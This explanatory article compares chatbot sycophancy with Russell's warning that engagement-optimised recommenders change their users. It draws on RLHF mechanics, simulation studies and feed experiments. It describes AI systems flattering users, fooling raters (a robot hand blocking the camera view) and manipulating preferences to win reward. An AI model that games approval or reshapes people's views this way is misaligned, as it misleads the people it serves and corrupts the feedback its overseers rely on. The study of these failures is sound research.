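# Chatbot sycophancy and Stuart Russell's warning about recommender systems

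## How recommenders and chat assistants learn from people

Sycophancy is the tendency of chat assistants to flatter their users and agree with them when they should not. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of a similar problem with recommender systems: a system rewarded for clicks will come to change its users into people who click more. Engineers train both recommenders and chat assistants by recording what people click on, like or prefer, and adjusting the software until it gets more of the same reactions. The comparison depends largely on two differences: whose reactions count, and how far into the future the software takes them into account.

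### Recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees next, such as posts, songs, films or products. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with search, which needs an explicit query and personalises its results much less. Recommenders often work without a query, and most find patterns across users, on the principle that people who liked one item also liked another.

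Recommender software usually ranks items by a score based on predicted engagement, meaning measured reactions such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. The social network X is unusually well documented because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models predict how the user will react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a final stage mixes the rest with advertisements.

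The score that orders the posts is a weighted sum, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write as

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight X gives it. In the code X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. A hypothetical post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. Another with a 40% chance of a like but only a 0.5% chance of a reply scores about 0.27, so it ranks below the first.

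X kept the additive form when it released its code again in January 2026, but the weights it published that August cut the weight of a reply to 5.0. If a like still counts for 0.5, the two invented posts now score 0.15 and about 0.23, so their order reverses even though the posts and the reader are the same. Li and Gao describe predicting reactions as a forecasting task and setting the weights as a judgement that the platform makes. The 2026 system also predicts unwelcome reactions, including blocking, muting and reporting, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

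Engagement is only indirect evidence that an item did someone any good. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people may reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. It adds that an explicit like is stronger evidence than a click. Platforms use engagement anyway because they can measure it, while data on what users get out of an item is rare. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) describes engagement as often only a crude proxy for that benefit.

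### One click or many

A system's horizon is the number of future steps of reward that its training takes into account. In reinforcement learning, where software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, the general objective is to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

r₀ is the reward now, and r₁ is the reward at the next step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. When γ = 0, only the present click counts.

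Suppose a video service can show a viewer either a cooking clip or the first part of a celebrity feud. She clicks on cooking clips 30% of the time and always will. She has a 20% chance of clicking on the feud today, but being shown it will interest her in the story, and she will click on its sequels half the time on later visits. A system that maximizes the chance of an immediate click shows the cooking clip. A system that maximizes total clicks over five visits, without discounting, compares 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 with 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2 and shows the feud. It accepts a lower chance of a click today because changing her taste brings more clicks later. A one-step system may still change its viewers' tastes, but its objective doesn't reward those changes.

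X's published score appears to be one-step, since each term concerns the reader's reaction to the post being scored. Platforms do have reasons to look further ahead. Subscription services, for example, depend on retention, although Stray and colleagues observe that current designs struggle with long-term outcomes. Optimising for the long term doesn't have to hurt users. In the mathematical model of *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, a platform that hardly discounts the future can achieve nearly the best possible engagement and user benefit together by mixing risky, potentially valuable items with popular ones. A long horizon gives a system an incentive to influence its users' future behaviour, and whether that influence helps or harms them depends on what earns the reward.

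### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A chat assistant starts as a language model, a network trained to continue text. At this stage it answers questions poorly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then rambles on about the governor of Florida and executive orders and produces scraps of web-page data. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies in the right format. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make it more likely to give answers that people rate highly.

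The procedure begins with the model writing two answers to the same prompt and a person picking the better one. Picking is easier than writing a good answer, and far easier than writing a formula for what makes an answer good. The choice is relative, so the chosen answer may still be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

Developers next fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They adjust it so that its scores reproduce the choices people made, under the assumption that

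P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. During fitting, each recorded comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is about 0.05 if the model scored the winner 3 points ahead and about 3.05 if it scored the winner 3 points behind.

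In the last stage the assistant writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities over possible answers have moved from where they started. A large β keeps them close to their starting values. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that served as the template for ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and about 31,000 for the final stage.

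This process can amplify small preferences among raters. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the fitted reward model gives the longer one a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. A policy that maximised the objective exactly would multiply the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 58, so a 60–40 preference among raters becomes a near-certainty in the assistant. Real training stops short of the exact maximum but pushes in the same direction, and the same arithmetic applies to any trait that raters favour, including flattery.

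Developers need the drift penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a strong optimiser finds the places where the approximation fails. Lambert describes a test at Anthropic in which researchers split their comparison data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained the assistant against one model and used the other as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's scores stopped carrying over to the second's.

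Standard RLHF has a short horizon. Each episode is one prompt and one answer, the reward covers the whole answer, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Developers can treat a long conversation as a sequence of steps, but Lambert describes the single step as the usual case. An assistant trained this way is therefore closer to the system that shows the cooking clip than to the one that plans five visits ahead.

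The reactions also come from different people. A recommender collects them from the person it serves, while the comparisons used to train the most popular chat models come largely from professional raters, who may never face the situation an ordinary user is in. John Schulman, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT, has prompted the question of whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the answers, to avoid sycophancy.

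### Other sources of reward

By 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats trained reward models, AI judges and rule-based checks as parallel options.

Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer to collect users' reactions. Whether a company trains on those clicks or only uses them to compare versions depends on the product.

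An AI judge is a second language model that replaces the human rater, often working from a written rubric. In *RubricArmor*'s (2026) scheme, the judge marks each criterion as passed or failed and the reward is the share passed, so an answer that meets eight of ten criteria earns 0.8. Some criteria are almost mechanical, such as "exactly five distinct artifacts" in a museum example that Lambert reproduces, while others, such as conveying a sense of intrigue, leave a lot of room for interpretation.

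Checkable rewards need no judge because a program verifies the result, such as a mathematical answer or code that has to pass tests. They account for a growing share of training, but developers still train models on approval too. The final round of training for DeepSeek's R1, a well-documented reasoning model, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

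Social media companies are combining recommenders with language models. X uses its own language model, Grok, to help moderate, annotate and rank posts, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the company's work to merge language models with the recommenders behind Facebook and Instagram.

### Sycophancy, and three ways to win approval

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. For example, a woman might tell an assistant that she is about to put her savings into a café, and paste in a budget that leaves out the rent. A sycophantic assistant would reply that the plan is thorough and that she is clearly ready, when a useful reply would mention the missing rent.

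If the budget had been complete, the same praise would have been fair. Agreement is not sycophantic when the facts support it, even if the user enjoys hearing it. Researchers therefore cannot identify a sycophantic answer from its wording alone. They have to know what a good answer would have been, or show that the assistant's verdict changes when only the user's stated opinion changes.

Definitions of sycophancy vary slightly. Lambert defines it as a model over-agreeing or flattering, even when this makes it less truthful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes models pandering to the biases of their evaluators. Truthfulness alone is too narrow a test, since an assistant can encourage a ruinous plan without saying anything false.

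The underlying problem, as Casper and colleagues describe it, is that training rewards what people evaluate positively, which is not always what is good. Software can exploit this difference by matching, misleading or changing the person who judges it.

Matching means fitting the answer to what the person already thinks. The café owner believed her budget was finished, and the assistant agreed by praising it. She may end the conversation with the same opinions she started with.

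Misleading people means giving them a false impression of the answer itself. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of reaching for it, because the viewers could not tell the difference. They misjudged what the hand was doing, but their preferences had not changed.

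Changing a person means altering what they believe or want so that they approve more easily afterwards. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) raises the possibility that a machine might gradually change people's preferences in ways that make them easier to satisfy. An assistant would do this if, over some months, it persuaded a careful reader to stop expecting sources, and she then began giving top marks to confident answers that had none.

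The categories can overlap, since hearing agreement every day may harden a person's opinion. But they call for different remedies. Raters who know the subject and have no stake in the user's opinion offer some protection against matching, and a second camera angle would have exposed the robot hand. Neither remedy does much about changing, because the careful reader now sees the answers accurately and sincerely likes them. To call her approval mistaken, someone has to decide whether her earlier or present standards should count, which Russell lists among the unsolved problems of his own approach.

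The comparison with recommenders therefore leaves open whether chatbot sycophancy is the failure Russell warned of, since his recommender alters its users and a flattering chatbot may only need to match them. It is also unclear whether his remedy would cure sycophancy. He proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it, which he formalises as an assistance game. Such an assistant might have reason to distrust users' approval, or it might read that approval as proof that they wanted flattery.

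## Russell's warning about recommender systems and the evidence for it

In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers software that picks posts for a social media feed to maximise the chance of a click. He argues that the software can do better than showing people what they already like if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can then choose items they are very likely to click on.

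A recommender can get more clicks from predictable users because it controls what they see. Suppose Ana clicks on half of all political posts and half of all sports posts, while Ben clicks on 90% of political posts and 10% of sports posts. If both see an even mixture, each clicks half the time. But a recommender that has learned Ben's habits can show him only politics and raise his click rate to 90%, while Ana's stays at 50% whichever of these posts she sees. If a few weeks of well-chosen posts could make Ana click as Ben does, the recommender could get 80% more clicks from her.

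Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the software will push people towards extremes. On this account, this happens without the software having a political purpose or anyone at the company wanting radical users. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO.

Russell uses this example in a broader case against giving machines fixed objectives. Most AI follows what he calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, he calls this model a mistake, because people can rarely specify their objectives completely outside artificial settings such as board games. He compares this to a genie's three wishes, where the third is always to undo the first two. He cites recommenders as his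 example of damage the standard model has already done with fairly simple software, and he expects more intelligent software to do more damage.

Russell has repeated the warning with varying degrees of confidence. According to Computing's *Social media*, he claimed in his BBC Reith Lectures that social media algorithms have changed what people take in more successfully than any dictator in history. He was more careful in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), saying that the algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He added that the answer is unknown because only the companies have the records of what people see and click on. In a later statement to US senators, Russell listed manipulation by recommender systems among the extensively studied risks of existing AI.

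In the 2022 interview, Russell describes changing people as a failure mode of any AI system that tries to satisfy human preferences. That description would cover chat assistants, although he was talking about social media. He concedes that a simple ban on changing preferences would not work, because reading the *Financial Times* changes them too.

### What the argument needs

A recommender will learn to change people only if it collects its reward from them after it has influenced them. Recommenders normally do, since tomorrow's clicks come from people who have already seen today's feed. Engineers could remove this condition by scoring each recommendation against a fixed model of what the person liked at the start, so that changing her would bring no reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, discuss this idea and point out that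 someone who became interested in politics on her own would still get hardly any political posts.

The horizon must also be long enough for the influence to pay. In the earlier example of the video service, showing the viewer a celebrity feud costs 0.1 expected clicks today and gains 0.2 on every later visit. If she keeps coming back indefinitely, the feud is worth showing when

0.2γ / (1 − γ) > 0.1

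which holds whenever the discount factor γ is above one third.

That calculation assumes that the first clip always interests her, and real people may be harder to influence. Suppose she will make four more visits, the system values later clicks as much as immediate ones, and it returns to cooking clips if the feud doesn't interest her. Each attempt loses 0.1 clicks and a success gains 0.8, so showing the feud increases total clicks only if it interests more than one such viewer in eight.

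Finally, training has to find the strategy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three stages. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score, revealed if the training method would tend to find that behaviour given enough data and a large enough model, and pursued if the trained system behaves that way. With a one-step recommender, the incentive to change people may be present but not revealed.

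Kasirzadeh and Evans define the last stage by comparing two worlds. In the first, recommendations affect what people want later, and in the second they don't. If systems trained the same way in each world would make different recommendations in the same situation, the system in the first world has learned to exploit its influence. A feed can do a lot of harm without meeting this definition. If outrage gets clicks today, a one-step system will show outrage in both worlds, however much the outrage changes people in the first.

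### Simulated users

This comparison is much easier with simulated people, whose preferences researchers can read directly and reset. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, describe the most detailed simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

Each simulated user has a preference that the model represents as a direction on a circle, and each item of content has a direction too. The engagement value of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender shows a selection of content, and the user picks an item x with probability

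P(x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) × exp(β × engagement value of x)

The number β measures how consistently people choose what they like. A user is about 55 times as likely to pick a perfect match as an equally common item at a right angle to her preference when β is 4, but less than three times as likely when β is 1. The researchers made β depend on the user's position on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Users near 270° are therefore the most predictable, like Ben in the earlier example.

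The researchers adapted their rule for how preferences change from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. After seeing a selection, a user expects future selections to be similar, and her preferences tend to shift towards ones that would make those selections more satisfying. All the users began with preferences near 130°, fairly close to the weaker peak.

Carroll and colleagues trained a one-step recommender (γ = 0) and a long-horizon one (γ = 0.99). The long-horizon system drove users away from their starting preferences and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The one-step system pushed them in the same direction, but much less. With a random recommender, which the researchers used as a stand-in for having no recommender, most users drifted towards the opposite peak.

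They then trained both kinds of system with a penalty meant to keep changes in users' preferences close to what the researchers considered "safe". They used two rough standards of safety: the user's starting preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with the random recommender. The penalised system earned reward for items that would have appealed to the user under her current preferences and under each of the two safe sets, with all three weighted equally.

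The table gives the total engagement value of the items users chose, as judged by each version of the user. For these results, the researchers trained and scored the systems with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
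| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the one-step system, but the users' original selves would have got nothing from their eventual choices. Judged by engagement alone, this would be the best of the four systems. With the penalty, the long-horizon system served the original selves best of all. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that a company dependent on advertising would be unlikely to consider slight.

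No real platform has full knowledge of its users, so the researchers repeated the exercise with a model of user behaviour fitted only to past selections and choices. The penalised long-horizon system did almost as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the same three measures. The fitted model was less reliable for detecting problems with the unpenalised system, because it overestimated how well that system served the two safe versions of the user, but it still ranked that system below the penalised one.

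The "safe" standards are crude, as the researchers acknowledge. A system that strictly preserved people's starting preferences would stop them from learning anything, and a random feed is a poor model of how people develop when left alone. The penalty will also discourage some changes that people would welcome. The simulation cannot show that real recommenders behave this way, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system could benefit from changing people. They write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

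Kasirzadeh and Evans built a smaller simulation of political recommendations. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each time a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on her own side's posts rises, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on field evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, though they call their version greatly simplified.

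They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. If ten right-wing posts brought the strong-left user to the maximum, the recommender would lose about 3 expected clicks while showing those posts and gain 7 over the following twenty.

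The system tracked only six numbers, which counted the posts it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked on. It had no representation of anyone's opinions. It did not use its strategy on centrists, since nothing in this simulation could polarise them, but it did use it on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

A crude alternative performed about as well. It recommended the first ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept settling on the polarising strategy although a safer one was available. But the result also suggests that a company could have given up the manipulation with little loss in performance, at least in this simulation. The comparison is imperfect, since the random phase also exposes users to some opposing posts.

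Krueger and colleagues tested whether a short horizon is enough to prevent this kind of behaviour. They set up a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program trained with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

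The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. But copies that cooperated had better conditions later and scored higher, so the selection step favoured them, and large populations often learned to cooperate. Q-learning with γ = 0 also learned to cooperate in three of the five runs shown in the paper, even without a selection step. The program tended to repeat its last action, so it was often cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated earlier, and it credited that reward to its current choice.

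In a toy news recommender, the same selection step made click predictions more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. In this simulation, seeing an article always raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The system can make its audience more predictable by driving some people away, without changing the minds of those who stay. Among systems with equally accurate predictions, those with the selection step caused larger changes only when accuracy exceeded about 60%, which suggests that less accurate systems could not learn this strategy.

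Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy that moves each copy to a different group of users at every step, so that it never benefits from having changed a group. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

All three simulations assume that recommendations change people, and by how much. They are good evidence that training can find the strategy when it increases reward, but they can't show whether recommendations change real people enough for it to do so.

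### The objection that people are too hard to change

Sceptical readers of *Human Compatible* raised this point in 2021. They accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users but doubted that existing ones had. They argued that making people more predictable is difficult, so any gain would be small compared with random variation in clicking and with the gain from showing people what they already like. And a recommender that introduces someone to a new channel may get years of extra clicks by telling her what is available, without changing what she wants.

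Defenders replied that people spend a lot of time on these platforms and repeatedly see the same clusters of videos, so the influence can build up. Russell makes a similar point in the World Economic Forum interview, where he describes hundreds of small nudges a day. Defenders also argued that partisan news channels seem to have transformed some of their viewers, though their evidence was mostly anecdotal. Others thought that if radicalising people is a good way for an algorithm to score well in training, it doesn't matter whether it does so "intentionally".

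Noise is probably the weaker part of the objection. Suppose a month of influence raises people's later click rate from 30% to 31%. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 33,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a large platform has far more users than that. To reproduce the effect, a learning system must also work out which of the thousands of posts someone saw that month caused it, and this is harder than detecting it.

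Immediate clicks are a harder explanation to rule out. Extreme posts may get clicks because they are shocking or entertaining, in which case a recommender would show them even to people whose opinions never moved. Evidence that a feed is full of extreme posts, or even that it makes people more extreme, would then not show that the algorithm had learned to change anyone.

### Experiments on real feeds

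Field experiments can at least test whether feeds change people's views. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest, which took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The study covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram, and a random share of them saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their political views and their feelings about the two parties were no less polarised than those of the other participants.

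Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, kept the ranking but cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Among 23,377 users, they found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

These results count against the idea that a few months of algorithmic ranking have a large effect on political attitudes. But the participants had already used the platforms, many of them for years, and removing the ranking might not reverse its earlier effects.

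An experiment on X supports that caution. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. People who switched away from it did not move back by a comparable amount. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Neither switch significantly affected party identification or hostility between supporters of the two parties.

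Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign (*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*). After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount.

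Real feeds can therefore affect political attitudes, though the effects found so far are modest and differ between platforms. None of these experiments tests whether an algorithm selected posts because of their effect on people's later behaviour. X's ranking could have favoured conservative activists because their posts got quick reactions, which its published score rewards. The lasting change in which accounts people followed comes closest to what Russell describes, since it brings later engagement. But people also follow new accounts when they discover something they already wanted.

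Political attitudes may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a recommender can get more clicks without changing them. It can give someone a taste for celebrity feuds, or a habit of checking her phone at breakfast, and experiments that measure only political attitudes would miss both changes.

### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders have traditionally aimed at people's immediate reactions, but companies including YouTube and Meta have increasingly experimented with reinforcement learning over longer periods. Facebook, for example, has used a form of Q-learning to decide when to send notifications. Using this method suggests some planning ahead, but it doesn't show how much the planning contributes or whether the system has learned to alter anyone's habits.

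In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, YouTube researchers Chen, Beutel, Covington and colleagues (2019) tested, on live traffic, a system that added up rewards over four to ten hours. Over that period, the system could favour a video that leads to an evening of watching, but it would not be rewarded directly for changing a viewer's politics over months.

The whole process may still optimize over a longer period than the code specifies. Companies compare versions of their recommenders and can keep the one that retains more users over several weeks. This resembles the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where programs that learned only from immediate rewards came to act as if they were planning ahead. Selection among a handful of versions is much weaker than selection among large populations every few steps of training, so the effect in practice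 could be slight. But it would still favor a version that changed users in ways that kept them using the service, even if every version had been trained only to predict the next click.

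## Is sycophancy the same failure?

Russell's recommender and a chat assistant trained on approval are both rewarded based on the responses of people their output can affect. Some researchers therefore treat flattery and manipulative feeds as results of the same training fault. Other researchers' observations suggest a simpler fault, in which an assistant repeats people's opinions back to them without changing them. The arguments for two separate failures are scattered across several works, but together they make a serious case.

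### The case for one failure

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, start from the general principle that training a system to maximise a reward signal gives it an incentive to influence the source of that signal by any means possible. That source is a person clicking on items in a feed or rating an assistant's answers. Developers can train either kind of system by deploying it, recording how people respond and retraining it, or by using simulated users. Williams and colleagues point out that both methods are standard for recommenders.

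*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses one mathematical model for both kinds of system. In the model, each system maximises its total gain over a session, which is viewing time for a video service and human approval for a language model.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable failure because models trained on ratings that reward affirmation stop distinguishing between comforting people and endorsing their beliefs.

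*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, develops the argument furthest. In one of its examples, an assistant changes its user in the way Russell warns that recommender systems do. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content.

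### A model of people who change

Most methods for training AI on human preferences assume that what a person wants stays fixed. They usually use a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores the move from state s to s′ after action a.

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ. The symbol θ stands for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she judges the machine's behaviour, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the world, so the transition probabilities take the form

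T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The researchers call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each version of the person can score the same action differently, so a developer has to decide which version's judgement counts, or the training procedure will determine this by default.

Under real-time reward, the person judges each step as she is at that step:

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

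Carroll and colleagues compare the objective of long-horizon recommenders to this one, because these systems add up clicks, each made by the user in her state at the time.

Under final reward, the person she has become by the end, θ_H, judges everything that led up to it:

R_θH(step 0) + R_θH(step 1) + R_θH(step 2) + …

Under myopic reward, only the next step counts, and she judges it as she is now.

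RLHF resembles either final or myopic reward, depending on what counts as a step. If each step is a single token, the fragment of text that a language model produces at a time, RLHF resembles final reward, because the answer starts influencing the annotator at its first word and she rates it at the end, in whatever state it has left her. If the whole answer is one step, ordinary RLHF is myopic, because it maximises the reward for the next answer and ignores the rest of the conversation.

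Carroll and colleagues use both descriptions. They admit that the token version is "somewhat stretching the interpretation of preference changes", since it treats every added word as a chance to alter what the annotator wants. It also assumes that she returns to the same starting state before reading each answer.

### The conspiracy example

A small example about a man called Bob shows the difference between these objectives. At each step, a system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100.

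Natural Bob hates the first conspiracy theory he is shown, but he wants more by the time he sees each later one. The table gives the running totals for a system that always does nothing and one that always shows conspiracy theories.

| Steps | Do nothing | Influence Bob, who rates each step as it happens | Influence Bob, who rates everything at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
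| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob yields a higher total reward than leaving him alone from the third step, when the totals are 100 and 30 points. If the interaction never ends and the system discounts later rewards, influence yields more whenever the discount factor is above 0.55. Converting Bob is therefore worth the initial loss only if the recommender plans far enough ahead.

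Under final reward, the first conspiracy theory gains 100 points instead of losing 100, because Bob has already changed by the time he gives his rating. The system has no loss to recover, so it doesn't need to plan ahead. This is the strongest reason to think that RLHF could produce the failure Russell warned about despite its short horizon.

With a myopic reward, the system instead leaves natural Bob alone, because 10 is better than −100. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it shows him conspiracy theories indefinitely. It gives each version of Bob what that version already likes, which is much closer to ordinary flattery than to conversion.

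The numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models of this kind in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the system could ever get from the original one, influencing the person becomes the best policy over a long enough horizon.

The reward can rise even if nobody wants the change. In another of their examples, a person in her original state gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. After being influenced, she gives 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her. In both states, she prefers by 5 points that the system leave her alone. Yet over three steps, a system that influences her twice and then stops collects 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points, while one that never influences her collects 15. An assistant could similarly increase its reward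 by turning strict raters into generous ones, even if they went on preferring the same answers.

The model doesn't represent whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues describe a case mathematically identical to Bob's, in which Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she is energised. Many people would object to what happens to Bob but approve of what happens to Diana.

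### Persuading raters or tailoring answers

Carroll and colleagues explain sycophancy in two ways. When they treat RLHF as final reward, they suggest that a model may try to persuade annotators to choose its answer by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. When they treat it as myopic, they suggest that the model infers something about the user's state of mind from her message and tailors its answer to that. Only the first explanation closely resembles Russell's warning, because tailoring can win approval without changing the user.

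Their definition of influence is broad enough to cover both. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it makes the person develop differently than she would have if the system had done nothing. This includes accidental side effects. Suppose the highest-scoring answer to an angry man is to agree with him, and agreement makes him angrier. The objective then creates an influence incentive even if his extra anger doesn't raise the assistant's score.

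Kasirzadeh and Evans's test is stricter. It compares what a system learns in a world where it can affect people with what it learns in a world where it can't. An assistant that agrees with the angry man in both worlds has not learned to exploit its influence over him. Russell's argument in *Human Compatible* also depends on the stricter idea, because the recommender he describes changes people to get more clicks from them later. By that standard, an assistant's flattery can be harmful without being the failure Russell describes.

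The definition of a cognitive state raises a similar problem because it includes beliefs. By that definition, an assistant that misleads an annotator about the quality of its answer has technically changed her reward function. But Carroll and colleagues say it seems strange to describe a change of belief as a change in her reward function if she still wants the same thing from the system. When the robot hand moved in front of the object, it fooled viewers into thinking it had succeeded, but they still wanted it to grasp the object.

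Loose use of the word "sycophancy" adds to the confusion. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) documents how its meaning varies between studies, and notes that one preprint replaced it with "agreeableness bias" two months after the first version. Two people who agree on all the facts can reach opposite conclusions about Russell's warning if one takes the word to mean persuasion and the other takes it to mean polite agreement.

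### The case for two failures

The usual evidence of sycophancy doesn't involve any change in the user's views. The 2023 survey *AI Deception* describes an early test in which researchers gave a model a short biography of a user, followed by a political question. When the biography described a Democrat, the model tended to support gun control. The test measured how closely the answer matched the user's presumed views, which stayed the same throughout.

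An assistant also gains less than a recommender from making people predictable. A recommender has to predict what Ana will click on, so it does better if her tastes become as one-sided as Ben's. But a user who asks an assistant about gun control often reveals her opinion in the question. The assistant can agree with Ana as easily as with Ben, and changing either one's opinion would not earn it more approval for agreeing.

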